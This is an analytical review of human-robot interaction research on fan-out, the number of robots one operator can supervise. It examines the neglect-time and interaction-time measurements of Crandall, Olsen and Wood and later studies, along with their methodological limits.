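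*Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses total demand to estimate how busy ten robots would keep one operator, extrapolating from measurements of a single robot. The robots learn tasks largely by themselves, with occasional human help. In a test-tube task, the robot needed 42 seconds of help in 1,365 seconds of operation, so ten such robots would keep one person busy for about 31% of the time. In the easiest of the four tasks, the figure was 8.5%. The paper warns that these averages do not limit simultaneous alerts or waiting times. If all ten test-tube robots called for help at once, the last would wait more than six minutes.

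### Why fan-out is an upper bound

In *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams*, Goodrich, McLain and colleagues (2007) call fan-out a mathematical bound. The bound depends on several assumptions under which the operator's work is easier than usual.

The derivation requires constant neglect and interaction times. In the earlier example, robots run for 30 seconds and take 10 seconds to instruct. With constant times, four robots keep the operator constantly busy, three are always running and none has to wait. If both times instead vary randomly around the same averages, following an exponential distribution, two or three robots sometimes stop together and have to queue, while at other times all four are running and the operator has nothing to do. The standard formula for a single repairer looking after several machines then gives an operator who is idle about 21% of the time, with an average of only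 2.4 robots running and 0.8 waiting.

Mau (2007), in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, concludes instead that fan-out is a lower bound. Using mathematical analysis and simulation, Mau finds that when times vary or robots differ, the largest team a person can manage is at least as large as the fan-out. The bound depends largely on what counts as managing a robot. If robots may wait, a fifth robot in the example above is worth having, because it raises the average number running from 2.4 to about 2.7 and uses some of the operator's idle time. If every robot has to get help as soon as its neglect time runs out, even four are too many. The equation was derived for this stricter requirement, under which variation can only hurt a team that has no time to spare.

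Goodrich and colleagues point out in their 2007 paper that the operator must also schedule the periods of neglect and interaction so that they do not conflict, and must respond promptly to reach the maximum. In one of their experiments, 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. When the robot could follow waypoints by itself and gave no alarm, people took significantly longer to notice that it had stopped. A sound and a flashing icon removed the difference. The more autonomous robot gave people time for other work, but without an alarm they lost some of the benefit by leaving it idle.

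To attend to a robot promptly, the operator must also judge correctly how long it will run. *Fan-Out Revisited* (Perkins, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) separates the time a robot can operate by itself from the time the operator believes it can. The robot's ability limits how long the operator can leave it alone, and an operator who returns too early uses only part of that time.

Another assumption is that interaction time stays the same as the team grows. Olsen and Wood expect it to increase, and Olsen and Goodrich attribute part of this to working memory, which has to hold the state of each robot, the mode of the interface and what each robot can do. This can greatly reduce fan-out. Suppose a robot has a neglect time of 60 seconds and takes 10 seconds to service when it is the only one, which gives a fan-out of 7. If every additional robot adds 1 second to each interaction, then in a team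 of six, servicing the other five robots while one is neglected takes 5 × 15 = 75 seconds, which exceeds the neglect time. In a team of five, servicing the other four takes 4 × 14 = 56 seconds, so the limit is five robots.

The equation also leaves no time for rest, since an operator at full fan-out is always working on some robot. *Human-in-the-Loop Task and Motion Planning for Imitation Learning* allows for breaks by limiting the share of time the operator is busy. If the limit is 80% of a shift, N × RAD can be at most 0.8, which reduces a fan-out of 4 to 3.2.

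Finally, the robots have to be independent, and there has to be work for all of them. If two robots carry a box together, the operator cannot instruct one and leave the other for half a minute, however long each could run alone. Robots can also affect one another by competing for the operator's attention. In an example from a 2003 paper by Goodrich and colleagues, two robots have to cross a room by one of three corridors. The quickest corridor is so narrow that the operator has to steer, so a robot that takes it uses all of the operator's attention, and the other has to take the slowest route without help.

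In a simplified version on a grid, the two robots need 11 steps each if neither tries the quick passage. If only one tries it, that robot needs 7 steps and the other needs 19. If both try, they get in each other's way and need 16 each. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each robot finishes sooner by trying the quick passage whatever the other does, but both finish sooner if neither tries it than if both do. Robots that choose their own level of autonomy do not have fixed attention demands, so a designer cannot measure one robot's RAD and add up the shares.

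### When a longer neglect time does not help

According to the equation, doubling the neglect time has the same effect on fan-out as halving the interaction time, but the two changes may have very different effects on the work that gets done. Suppose the robot, which runs for 30 seconds and needs 10 seconds of instruction, moves at 1 metre per second and stands still while the operator instructs it. The table compares it with three altered versions, each in a full team.

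| Robot | NT | IT | Fan-out | Robots moving | Team's total speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 s | 10 s | 4 | 3 | 3 m/s |
| Half the speed | 60 s | 10 s | 7 | 6 | 3 m/s |
| Longer runs, but slower to instruct | 60 s | 30 s | 3 | 2 | 2 m/s |
| Quicker to instruct | 30 s | 5 s | 7 | 6 | 6 m/s |

Slowing the robot down raises the fan-out from 4 to 7, but the owner has to pay for three more robots to do the same work. Each command still moves a robot 30 metres, and the operator still gives one command every 10 seconds, so seven robots cover the same total distance per minute as four did.

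The robot that is slower to instruct is like the one that is commanded in predicate logic. It drives twice as far on each command, but the operator needs three times as long to give one. NT/IT falls from 3 to 2, and the team becomes smaller and slower. Greater autonomy increases fan-out only if neglect time grows by a larger factor than interaction time.

Making the robots quicker to instruct also gives a fan-out of 7, but the team covers twice as much ground as it would with robots that drive at half speed. A robot that ran for 60 seconds at full speed and still took 10 seconds to instruct would do just as well as the one that is quicker to instruct. Fan-out alone would not distinguish either of them from the half-speed robot. Olsen and Goodrich think that neglect time depends mainly on what the robot can do, so they advise interface designers to concentrate on reducing interaction effort.

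## Experiments with one robot and a distracting task

Researchers have to measure a robot's neglect time and interaction time with real operators, because its specifications don't include either. *Towards Developing Effective Human-Robot Systems* (Crandall, 2003) gives the fullest account of how to do this.

### Driving while doing sums

Crandall first had four people drive a real robot around the top floor of the computer science building, each using a joystick in the right hand while clicking on the answers to two-digit sums with the left. They did this once with direct control, in which the robot followed the joystick, and once with shared control, in which it also used its sonar to steer away from obstacles. Seven people later did the same in a simulator. Driving performance in the table is the shortest possible time for the course divided by the time taken.

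| Average result | Real robot, shared | Real robot, direct | Simulator, shared | Simulator, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent on sums | 57% | 38% | 72% | 64% |
| Driving performance | 85% | 63% | 93% | 84% |
| Sums attempted per minute | 12.0 | 7.3 | 13.2 | 10.9 |

Shared control gave people more time for arithmetic, and the robot still completed the course faster. The advantage was smaller in the simulator, where sensors and wheels worked perfectly.

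However, this experiment could not measure neglect time. Crandall counted people as neglecting the robot whenever an unanswered sum was on the screen, but they must often have been steering as well. A joystick robot stops when nobody steers it, so if people had ignored the robot 57% of the time, its performance could not have exceeded 43%. To draw a neglect curve, the experimenter needs to know how long the operator's attention has been elsewhere and the robot's performance score at every moment of the drive.

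### Scoring progress from moment to moment

Crandall calls this score instantaneous performance and, for a robot driving to a goal, calculates it over short intervals:

performance = (distance to goal before − distance to goal after) / (top speed × time elapsed).

The simulated robots in the main study had a top speed of 30 inches per second. In 2 seconds, such a robot could get at most 60 inches closer to its goal, so one that gets 45 inches closer scores 0.75. If it ends up 45 inches further away, it scores −0.75. (The formula printed in the thesis divides by the elapsed time twice, which would give half the correct score in this example.)

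The distance is the length of the shortest route through the building, which the software finds from a map of the intersections. A robot that has to drive away from its goal to get around a wall therefore gets full credit. Robots can sometimes take a shorter path than the mapped route by cutting a corner, so the software limits scores to the range from −1 to 1.

The best possible progress is calculated without accounting for clutter. A robot scores zero while it turns on the spot, even if it has to turn, and it loses points for driving around a box. As a result, few robots score close to 1 for long. Even with a person steering continuously in a fairly simple world, average performance peaked between 0.5 and 0.6, so a threshold of 0.5 is demanding.

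The score works well for navigation, where the distance left to travel is known at every moment. Crandall leaves aside tasks in which performance is clear only at the end. For example, it is much harder to say how much progress a robot searching rooms for casualties made in the last half second.

### Scoring the surroundings

Neglect time depends on the robot's surroundings, so Crandall also needed a measure of how difficult those surroundings were. The complexity score runs from 0 to 1 and combines clutter with branching, which is how often the robot comes to a junction.

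To measure branching, the software uses the robot's ring of 16 sonars to count the directions in which it could travel. It subtracts two, because a plain corridor has two directions, and divides the result by two. A corridor scores 0, a T-junction 0.5 and a crossroads 1. The branching score is an average over the last 800 inches of travel, about 25 to 30 seconds of driving, weighted toward the most recent positions.

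The clutter score adds up how erratically the robot has been changing direction, how much its speed has varied, and how much its sonar readings have changed. The two scores are then combined:

complexity = branching + 0.71 × clutter,

with a maximum of 1. Crandall chose the weights so that branching and clutter would contribute equally on average. A branching score of 0.2 and a clutter score of 0.3, for example, give a complexity of about 0.41. Two of the mazes in the study, one visibly harder than the other, averaged 0.373 and 0.216.

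The clutter score comes partly from the robot's own movements, so a robot that dithers in an empty corridor, often changing direction and speed, makes the corridor look cluttered. Some of the link between high complexity and poor performance may therefore be circular. Crandall found that performance fell more regularly with complexity when the score used clutter alone than when it included branching. This could be because clutter matters more than branching, but circularity would produce the same pattern. Comparisons between control schemes at the same complexity are less affected, because Crandall found that the schemes produced similar scores in practice.

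### Keeping people away from the robot

The main study involved 40 computer science and engineering undergraduates who had never driven the robots before. Each took part in three ten-minute sessions, for a total of 120 sessions, and used two of the three interaction schemes. All three schemes included the same automatic obstacle avoidance.

| Scheme | How the operator gives commands | Sessions | Enforced neglect |
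|---|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | Steers with a joystick | 15 | 10 s |
| Point-to-point | Clicks on what to do at the next intersection | 48 | 5, 10, 15, 20, 25 or 30 s |
| Scripted | Places a series of markers on a map | 57 | 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 or 60 s |

The operator guided a simulated robot through a maze to a goal, and when the robot arrived, a new goal appeared. The operator attended to the robot for as long as they liked, then clicked a button marked "Done". The computer then picked a neglect period at random, and the operator could not return to that robot until the period was over. Meanwhile, they guided a second robot, which had its own goal, or did two-digit sums if both robots were in a neglect period. The second robot distracted the operator and doubled the data from each session.

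Teleoperation needed a different procedure, because people had little reason to click "Done" and let the robot stop. After ten seconds, the computer switched them from controlling the robot to solving a sum.

The random neglect periods are the best feature of the design. If operators could choose when to return, they would probably go back sooner to a robot in trouble. The longest neglect periods would then come mostly from robots that were doing well, and the neglect curve would look too flat. Drawing the periods at random largely prevents this, although a robot still had to wait longer if its period ended while the operator was busy with the other robot.

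People could also still see where each robot was while they neglected it, because the sums replaced its camera picture, sonar display and controls but left the map on the screen. An operator could glance at the map between sums and return with some idea of the robot's situation. This may have made the switching costs in the study smaller than they would be for an operator who had looked away.

### From samples to curves

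Throughout the session, the software recorded each robot's performance, the complexity of its surroundings and the time since the operator had left or returned. Crandall then sorted the records into bins half a second wide for time and 0.05 wide for complexity. The recovery data also had a separate bin for each length of neglect. The average in each bin gives one point on a curve.

With so many bins, some had very little data. For scripted robots returning from 60 seconds of neglect, the bin at complexity 0.35 had only 5 samples, while its neighbors had 42 and 36. In much of the point-to-point and scripted data, every other complexity bin was almost empty. Crandall filled the gaps by interpolating and by smoothing across complexity with a Gaussian filter, which takes an average that weights the nearest bins most. Both methods are reasonable if performance changes gradually with complexity,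 but they would hide a sudden drop. The results are least reliable for very simple and very complex surroundings, which had few samples.

### What the simulation study found

Crandall and colleagues report the curves for a complexity of 0.35 as typical. When the operator returned after a long absence, a joystick robot regained its peak performance within a few seconds. Robots using the other schemes took about ten seconds longer. Point-to-point robots eventually reached about the same level as joystick robots, while scripted robots levelled off lower.

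The order was very different during neglect. After 30 seconds, scripted robots were still working at about 40% of capacity, while joystick robots were at zero and point-to-point robots were at or near zero. A joystick robot scores zero because it stands still. A point-to-point robot keeps moving after carrying out its last command, but without further instructions it is as likely to move away from its goal as towards it, so its average is also zero. An operator returning to a point-to-point robot may therefore find it a long way from where they left it.

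More complex surroundings reduced the performance of the point-to-point robots most. At a complexity of 0.2, their average performance fell from 0.6 to 0.15 in 30 seconds of neglect. At a complexity of 0.6, it fell from about 0.42 to almost zero in 12 seconds. Scripted robots were still making some progress after a minute of neglect at every complexity Crandall plotted.

Point-to-point robots neglected for 10, 20 and 30 seconds had almost the same recovery curve after the first 4 or 5 seconds. Crandall concludes that people worked out the robot's situation afresh from the screen each time instead of relying on memory. If so, a better display should shorten interactions even after short periods of neglect.

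For scripted robots, the length of neglect mattered for a different reason. After 20 or 40 seconds, the operator often found the robot still working through its markers, checked it briefly and moved on. After 60 seconds, the robot was more likely to have reached its goal and to need a whole new route. The average interaction was then much longer in moderately and highly complex surroundings. Interaction time can jump when the robot runs out of instructions, so a designer should not extrapolate from interaction times measured after short periods of neglect.

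Scores also varied widely around the averages. At a complexity of 0.25, after ten seconds of steering, a joystick robot scored at least 0.2 only about 70% of the time and above 0.8 about 30% of the time. Most of the low scores came from robots that were standing still, turning or getting around an obstacle. Because the method records the whole range of scores, a designer can also set a threshold as a probability. Crandall and colleagues suggest, for example, requiring 90% confidence that the robot won't fail.

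### When an interaction ends

The recovery curves are harder to interpret than the neglect curves because the experimenters controlled when operators returned to a robot but not when they left it. Suppose some operators leave after 8 seconds because their robot is clearly on its way, while others stay for 20 because theirs is stuck behind a box. The data for the twentieth second then come mainly from robots in difficulty. To draw the curves, Crandall assumed that a robot whose operator had left would have kept performing at the same level if the operator had stayed.

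Crandall acknowledges that this assumption is false for scripted robots. A scripted robot often had to turn on the spot to face its first marker, and many operators turned their attention elsewhere before it set off. Its performance therefore kept rising for a few seconds after they stopped attending to it, so the recovery curve makes scripted robots look worse than they were.

This also complicates the definition of interaction time. In theory, it lasts until the robot is back at its peak, but a scripted robot reached its peak after the interaction was over. Crandall and colleagues calculated interaction times from the average time operators stayed after a given length of neglect. That average includes any time people spent watching a robot that no longer needed them. In complex surroundings, for example, people stayed longer with point-to-point robots because they did not trust them to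 carry out the command. A more trusting operator might have had a shorter interaction time with the same robot.

The lockout may also have changed people's behaviour. Operators who know they cannot return for up to a minute have a good reason to place extra markers before leaving, which would lengthen both the interaction and the time the robot could run afterwards. Operators who could return at any time might prefer shorter, more frequent visits, and the experiment does not show what the two times would be in that case.

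### Attention demand against performance

From the two curves, Crandall could calculate each performance threshold's robot attention demand (RAD) on the operator and its average performance over a full cycle. Repeating the calculation for many thresholds produces a series of points on a graph of performance against attention demand. The best schemes have points towards the top left, where performance is high and attention demand is low.

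At a complexity of 0.2, point-to-point robots could perform better than scripted ones, but they needed more attention. As complexity increased, they quickly came to perform worse and need even more attention. Scripted robots lost much less performance, and for most complexities they did about as well on average as joystick robots, which took all of the operator's time. Crandall and Goodrich conclude that unless one scheme both performs better and needs less attention, the choice depends on how much attention the operator can spare.

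The graphs also have a peak. For point-to-point robots at a complexity of 0.2, average performance improved until the robot was taking about half of the operator's time, and then declined. An attention demand of 0.3 gave only slightly lower performance than 0.5, but it allows three robots per operator instead of two. Crandall and colleagues measured a similar peak in their exploration task with 13 people and called it a "sweetspot".

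Nobody in the 40-person study was told to give a robot 70% of their time, so the results don't establish that operators spoiled the robots' work by interfering too much. Crandall calculated the points by combining the two curves, and the decline may come partly from how the curves fit together. Each visit begins with a few seconds in which performance doesn't improve, while a point-to-point robot does some of its best work just after the operator has left. Shorter cycles contain more of those first seconds and less of the time just after the operator leaves. Operators' tendency to stay with struggling robots would also lower average performance under supervision. An experimenter would have to assign different amounts of attention at random to find out whether extra attention does harm.

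### A real robot in a condemned building

Because simulated robots don't misread their sensors or lose track of where they are, Crandall and colleagues repeated the measurements in a condemned building with a Pioneer, a wheeled robot with a camera, sonar and a laser range-finder. They set up a simple course and a more complex one, using boxes to create clutter and maze-like passages. Eight college students operated the robot using the point-to-point and scripted schemes. This time the distraction was the video game Tetris.

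As in the simulator, scripted robots lost performance more slowly during neglect. Scripted control had been better in almost every respect in the simulator, but in the building point-to-point control reached higher performance on both courses. The designer therefore had to choose between higher performance with point-to-point control and less work for the operator with scripted control.

Crandall and colleagues attribute the change largely to poor localization, meaning errors in the robot's estimate of its own position. A scripted command specifies a point on a map. If the robot's estimate is off by a metre, it will drive to the wrong point, perhaps on the far side of a doorway. A point-to-point command depends on what the robot senses around it, so an error in its estimated map position matters much less.

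This explanation is plausible, but the studies differed in more than localization. The eight students had already driven the robot with a similar interface, whereas the 40 people in the simulator study were beginners, and practice may have helped more with one scheme than with the other. The eight students also played Tetris instead of doing sums and guiding a second robot. With only eight people, the study is better evidence that the ranking can change outside a simulator than of how large the difference is.

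A neglect time can also become out of date. If the robot had a better way of finding its position, the scripted curves should improve even if the operator's screen and commands stayed the same. The 2003 and 2005 figures are therefore useful for demonstrating the method, but of little use for estimating how long an operator could leave a current robot.

### Fan-out without the curves

Later experimenters have often skipped the curves and measured attention demand directly, by recording how much of a session people spend on the robot. *Plan or not* (2014) describes a search-and-rescue experiment of this kind. Nineteen student volunteers each spent 20 minutes guiding a simulated Nao, a small humanoid robot, through a damaged office building. They tried to report the number of casualties in as many of its 16 rooms as possible. Some doors between rooms were blocked, and only the human knew which.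 In spare moments, the volunteers solved three-dimensional visual puzzles.

After each action, the robot beeped and displayed a list of things it could do next. In half of the experiment, the robot could plan the whole mission. It highlighted the next step in its plan and took that step if the person did not respond within 10 seconds. In the other half, the robot could not plan and waited until the person chose an action.

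People working with the planning robot gave it a significantly smaller share of their time. They spent longer on the puzzles and solved them more accurately, and their teams also did better at the search. The fan-outs were 2.30 with planning and 1.66 without, which correspond to attention demands of about 0.43 and 0.60. Rounded down to whole robots, that is two per operator instead of one. However, the volunteers' ratings of their own mental workload did not differ significantly between the groups.

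These fan-outs reflect how much attention people gave the robot, which may not be how much it needed. The experimenters also ran the planning robot three times without human help, and it did at least as well as the robot without planning did with a person in charge. If that level of performance were good enough, the planning robot would need no attention and its fan-out would be unlimited. The figure of 2.30 applies to the higher level these volunteers reached. Because the study set no performance threshold, a designer can't use that figure to work out how many robots a person could run at any other level.

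Attention demand also changed during the session. People gradually let the planning robot act by itself more often, but towards the end they stepped in more again, possibly to finish a few more rooms before time ran out. A fan-out based on average attention demand would overstate how many robots an operator could handle in the last few minutes.

*Human-Robot Interaction using VAHR* (Amine, Aldilati and colleagues, 2023) compared giving robots commands by mouse and keyboard with giving them through Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. Ten people each used both methods to direct a pair of simulated delivery robots while assembling a real jigsaw puzzle.

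| Average per run | Voice | Mouse and keyboard |
|---|---|---|
| Interaction time | 111 s | 175 s |
| Neglect time | 142 s | 59 s |
| Attention demand | 0.44 | 0.75 |
| Jigsaw pieces placed | 13 | 8 |

The interaction and neglect times here are totals for a whole run. They add up to almost exactly the average run length, 254 seconds with voice and 234 with mouse and keyboard. Their ratio gives the share of time spent on the robots, but they do not show how long a robot could work between interactions. A robot that needs one long interaction and a robot that needs a dozen short ones could have the same totals.

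Amine and colleagues also report "fan-outs" of 578 and 314 seconds, which they get by dividing the length of the run by the attention demand. These are times, whereas fan-out is a number of robots. The usual formula, 1/RAD, gives 2.3 for voice and 1.3 for mouse and keyboard, but these are numbers of pairs because the interaction time covers both robots. If the robots shared the operator's attention equally and further robots needed the same amount, one person could run about 4.5 robots by voice or 2.7 with mouse and keyboard. These estimates are a considerable extrapolation, since nobody in the experiment ran more than two robots.

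### Operators and distractions

Using a jigsaw as the distracting task probably favored the voice interface, because a person can speak to a robot while looking for the next piece but has to put the piece down to use a mouse. This fits Wickens's proposal that people have partly separate mental resources for different kinds of task. If the distraction had involved talking, such as answering radio calls, voice commands might have had a much smaller advantage or none.

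The same problem affects the earlier studies. Sums, Tetris and a second robot all take attention away from the first robot, but they may not leave the operator equally ready to return to it. Crandall and colleagues did not examine how the secondary task affects interaction time. For predicting fan-out, a second robot of the same kind is the most realistic distraction, because the operator of a team would be switching between robots. The 40-person study used both a second robot and sums, so its interaction times are averages over two kinds of interruption.

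Results also depend on the operators' skill. Crandall and colleagues warn that their measurements apply only to people as skilled as those in the study. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) gives some idea of how skill could matter. Novices in this study tended to wait for an obvious sign of trouble, such as a stopped robot. Experienced operators gave the robot time to explore by itself, then stepped in when they saw it navigating inefficiently. One participant with intermediate experience waited 10 to 20 seconds when the robot was stuck against a wall, because it sometimes freed itself.

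Under enforced neglect, the computer decides when the operator may return, so these differences don't affect the neglect curve. This helps in measuring the robot but makes it harder to predict what a particular operator will achieve, because in ordinary work operators decide for themselves when a robot needs help. In the 40-person study, the computer also decided which robot to present next, so the interaction times exclude the time an operator would spend choosing one.

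### Measuring with fewer people

The 120 sessions included 20 hours of driving, and each participant needed about an hour with training and breaks. The sessions produced curves for only three interaction schemes in one kind of task. A change to the robot or the interface would in principle require new measurements. Crandall and Goodrich acknowledge that such studies are very time-consuming and sometimes impractical, which may be one reason later researchers have preferred simpler estimates. Xu and colleagues, for example, based their drone fleet sizes on interaction timings from three pilot studies.

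Crandall tested a reduced version of the full method, with three sessions for teleoperation and six for each of the other two schemes, 15 in all. To make up for the missing data, this version smooths more heavily across complexity and also counts each sample towards neighbouring neglect times. For example, a sample from a scripted robot after 20 seconds of neglect counts half as much towards the estimate for 30 seconds.

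Crandall tried this on two randomly chosen sets of sessions from the main study. Both times, the scripted scheme again outperformed point-to-point control, and the average curves were usually within 0.2 of the originals. The test somewhat favoured a close match, because the small samples came from the same data as the original curves.

An error of 0.2 is also large on a scale where the best robots average about 0.6. In the worked example with invented numbers, a threshold of 0.4 gave a neglect time of 24.7 seconds. If the measured curve were 0.2 too low throughout, the estimate would be 8.5 seconds, and if it were 0.2 too high, 52.5 seconds. A few sessions may be enough to choose between two clearly different interfaces, but deciding how many robots to give each operator requires much more data.

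## Experiments with more robots than one person can use

Estimating fan-out from one robot's performance curves takes many sessions, and the estimate leaves out the work of choosing between robots. In 2004, Olsen and Wood measured fan-out more directly by giving people more simulated robots than anyone could keep busy and counting how many were moving. They then used that count to work out how long each interaction took.

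### From neglect time to activity time

Olsen and Wood first tried to measure neglect time without a user. They placed a simulated robot at a random point in a maze, gave it a random goal, and timed how long it ran before it reached the goal or stopped making progress. A computer can repeat this trial thousands of times, and the average time depends only on the robot and the maze.

However, the results did not fit the fan-out equation. Videotapes of people using the robots showed that the measured neglect times were consistently too long. Users regularly redirected a robot that was heading for a dead end, and people who did not trust a robot gave it only nearby goals. The trials without a user also could not show how much of a robot's running time overlapped with the user's attention to it.

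Olsen and Wood therefore switched to activity time, which ends early if the user gives the robot a new command. They averaged it over all the robots in an experiment. It was easy to record because a moving robot in their mazes was always getting closer to its goal, so the software only had to note which robots were moving. It is harder to tell whether a more capable robot is making progress, because it may back away from a threat or take a detour.

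Activity time fits actual use better, but it describes the robot and its user together. A designer can't measure it before people have used the robot, and it may change as they get used to the robot.

### Two ways to measure fan-out directly

One way to measure fan-out is to have people do the same task with one robot, then two, then three, and so on. Results should improve with each extra robot until the user has no attention left, then level off, or get worse if the surplus robots still need attention. The fan-out is the team size at which results stop improving. This plateau method measures whether another robot helps to get the task done, which is what the designer ultimately cares about.

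These experiments also take a lot of time. Olsen and Wood imagine a team whose plateau might be anywhere from 4 to 12 robots, which leaves nine team sizes to test. If ten people each did a 20-minute task once at every size, they would spend 30 hours in total, and the result would apply to only one kind of robot with one interface.

Olsen and Wood illustrate the plateau with a graph that is only a sketch, and they report no experiment in which they varied the number of robots. Later authors have nevertheless cited the plateau as a finding. Becker, Ertel and McLurkin (2014), in *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments*, write that the 2004 user studies indicated a plateau of about eight robots, and *Steering a Particle Swarm Using Global Inputs and Swarm Statistics* (2017) repeats the figure. The 2004 paper contains no such result, and its closest figure, a range of 4 to 12 robots, is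 a hypothetical example.

Olsen and Wood gave each user far more robots than seemed reasonable, had software count the active ones at regular intervals, and averaged the counts. If four robots are active at one check, six at the next and five at the third, the fan-out is 5. This active-count method takes much less testing because a single run gives an estimate.

The active count is only an approximation because the surplus robots take up some of the user's attention, although Olsen and Wood think it is good enough for comparing interfaces. It includes every moving robot, even if two are exploring the same passage. It also gives only the number of robots at work, not the size of the team. According to Olsen and Goodrich, the plateau and the active count give similar results "but on different scales", though they give no data for the comparison.

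### When the task has no room for more robots

A low active count may mean that the user has no attention to spare, or that the task has no useful work for another robot. Olsen and Wood call the second case task saturation, and it spoiled their early trials. All the robots started in the upper left corner of the maze, where they got in each other's way. Once a few robots got clear, users concentrated on those and left the rest behind. Nobody worked with the robots for more than two hours, which was too little time to learn how to bring in the ones left behind. Spreading the robots around the edge of the maze solved the problem but made the search less realistic.

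Olsen and Wood also tested two versions of the maze, one fully visible from the start and one in which each area stayed dark until a robot had visited it. These turned out to be different tasks, though Olsen and Wood had thought of them as two interfaces. Users who could see the whole maze only had to plan routes to targets in known places, while a hidden maze had to be explored, which gave many more robots something to do. Because the visible mazes saturated much earlier, all the later tests used hidden ones.

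In 18 hidden-maze runs by eight people using the most capable robots, the number of active robots rose at first, as users got them moving, and then fell as fewer targets remained. The average fan-out over a whole run is therefore lower than the number of robots the user was handling at the busiest time.

Other researchers have since used the active count, with the same difficulty. In *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, Whetten, Goodrich and Guo had people use six robots to search five buildings for simulated bombs. Every 30 seconds for 20 minutes, they counted the robots each person was controlling. People working alone controlled 3.47 robots on average, and people working in pairs controlled 2.19 each. They attribute the difference to task saturation, meaning that extra robots could do little to speed up a search of five buildings. Some decline was also inevitable, because two people sharing six robots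 can't average more than three each.

In another version of the task, people supervised 14 robots and also had to clear mines. Fan-out was again more than 35% lower for people in pairs, but they answered 42% more questions from a simulated commander than people working alone. They evidently had attention to spare, so their low fan-out did not show how many robots they could have managed. Whetten and colleagues conclude that fan-out can fall without a loss of performance. This conclusion is less certain, because in the bombs-only task people in pairs found 3.56 bombs each, compared with 5 for people working alone. The difference was not statistically significant, but only eight people worked alone in that task, so the experiment could easily have missed a real decline.

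### The maze races

Olsen and Wood gave people three types of robot. The simple robot headed straight for its goal and stopped at the first obstacle. The bouncing robot glanced off obstacles as long as it could get closer to its goal, but it never backed up, so it got stuck in dead ends. The planning robot could see everything within a certain radius and recalculated its route after every movement. It could avoid a small dead end but not one that extended beyond its view. The user controlled all three by dragging a small square to where the robot should go. None of the robots ever crashed or broke down, which probably made people trust them more than they would trust real ones.

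At first, students took part individually for pay, after about half an hour of training and practice with each type of robot. Some put in the time only to get paid, and their fan-outs were low, even though the videotapes suggested they could easily have done better. Olsen and Wood then held races in which eight people sat in a room at identical workstations with identical mazes, and the first three to finish each race won cash prizes. Fan-outs became much higher and more uniform. An active count therefore depends partly on how hard people are trying, and a bored operator can make a robot seem to need more attention than it does.

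The purpose of the races was to test the fan-out equation. Olsen and Wood could measure activity time and fan-out but not interaction time, so they calculated interaction effort instead,

IE = AT/FO.

They reasoned that the interface should determine interaction effort. If the equation is right, three types of robot with very different activity times but the same interface should have the same interaction effort.

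In the first competition, obstacles filled 35% of the maze. Each person had 18 robots and had to find 10 targets. They ran two races with simple robots, three with bouncing robots and three with planning robots, for a total of 64 runs. A second competition was the same except that obstacles filled 22% of the maze.

| Robot | Obstacle density | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
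| Simple | 35% | 1.46 | 4.36 | 3.06 |
| Bouncing | 35% | 2.94 | 7.82 | 2.77 |
| Planning | 35% | 5.11 | 14.42 | 2.88 |
| Simple | 22% | 1.84 | 4.99 | 2.88 |
| Bouncing | 22% | 3.36 | 11.36 | 3.38 |
| Planning | 22% | 9.09 | 24.18 | 2.69 |

The paper gives no unit for activity time, but it is presumably seconds. The interaction efforts differ slightly from the printed activity times divided by the fan-outs, perhaps because Olsen and Wood calculated each run's effort before averaging.

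With the denser obstacles, planning robots ran more than three times as long per command as simple ones, and people kept about three and a half times as many of them moving. Interaction effort varied by only about 10%. With fewer obstacles, all three types of robot ran longer and fan-out rose, as Olsen and Wood had predicted. Interaction effort did not differ significantly between the robots in either competition.

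A lack of significant differences is weak evidence that the values are equal, especially with only eight competitors. Olsen and Wood also report only averages, not how much people varied. For bouncing robots, interaction effort was 22% higher with fewer obstacles than with more, although the interface was the same.

### A smaller screen and faster robots

To be useful to designers, interaction effort should increase when the interface gets worse. In a third competition, Olsen and Wood repeated the first with a display of 800 by 600 pixels instead of 1600 by 1200. The maze no longer fitted on the screen, so people had to scroll.

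| Robot | Fan-out, large display | Fan-out, small display | Effort, large display | Effort, small display | Increase in effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 1.46 | 1.12 | 3.06 | 4.48 | 46% |
| Bouncing | 2.94 | 2.47 | 2.77 | 3.47 | 25% |
| Planning | 5.11 | 3.97 | 2.88 | 3.63 | 26% |

Interaction effort rose for all three robots, as it should if it measures interface quality. But the 25% increase for bouncing robots is hardly larger than the 22% increase from removing obstacles. A designer who tested a new interface with only one type of robot and found a difference of this size could not be confident that the interface had caused it. An increase for all three types is more convincing evidence.

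The simple robots were also an exception on the small display. Their interaction effort differed significantly from that of the bouncing and planning robots, which still had about the same effort. Olsen and Wood's explanation is that when fan-out is barely above 1, the user is absorbed in a single robot and spends nearly all the time giving commands. With more robots running, people spend more of the interaction planning, even though the interface is the same.

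They looked into this further in a fourth competition by varying the robots' speed. Speed affects how long the user can leave a robot alone, but not the robot's intelligence or the interface. The last column below is fan-out multiplied by speed, which gives the combined speed of all the moving robots in the simulator's units.

| Robot | Speed | Fan-out | Activity time | Interaction effort | Combined speed |
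|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 3 | 2.54 | 7.21 | 3.05 | 7.6 |
| Simple | 6 | 1.21 | 3.51 | 3.09 | 7.3 |
| Simple | 9 | 0.89 | 3.26 | 3.67 | 8.0 |
| Bouncing | 3 | 4.44 | 13.54 | 3.51 | 13.3 |
| Bouncing | 6 | 3.11 | 9.60 | 3.10 | 18.7 |
| Bouncing | 9 | 1.97 | 5.76 | 2.94 | 17.7 |
| Bouncing | 12 | 1.82 | 4.42 | 2.51 | 21.8 |
| Bouncing | 15 | 1.62 | 4.04 | 2.53 | 24.3 |

As expected, faster robots had shorter activity times and lower fan-outs. The fastest simple robots had a fan-out of 0.89, so people could not keep even one of them moving all the time. These robots had clearly higher interaction effort than the slower simple robots, which again suggests that something changes when fan-out gets close to 1.

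For bouncing robots, interaction effort mostly declined as speed increased. Olsen and Wood attribute this to the falling fan-out, because a user with fewer active robots spends less time monitoring them and working out what each one is doing. This is plausible, but the evidence depends on how one calculates the averages. Dividing the printed activity times by the printed fan-outs gives interaction efforts of 3.05, 3.09, 2.92, 2.43 and 2.49, in order of increasing speed. By this calculation, interaction effort hardly changes as fan-out drops from 4.4 to 2.0, although the saving in monitoring should be greatest there. Most of the decline comes between speeds 9 and 12, where fan-out barely changes.

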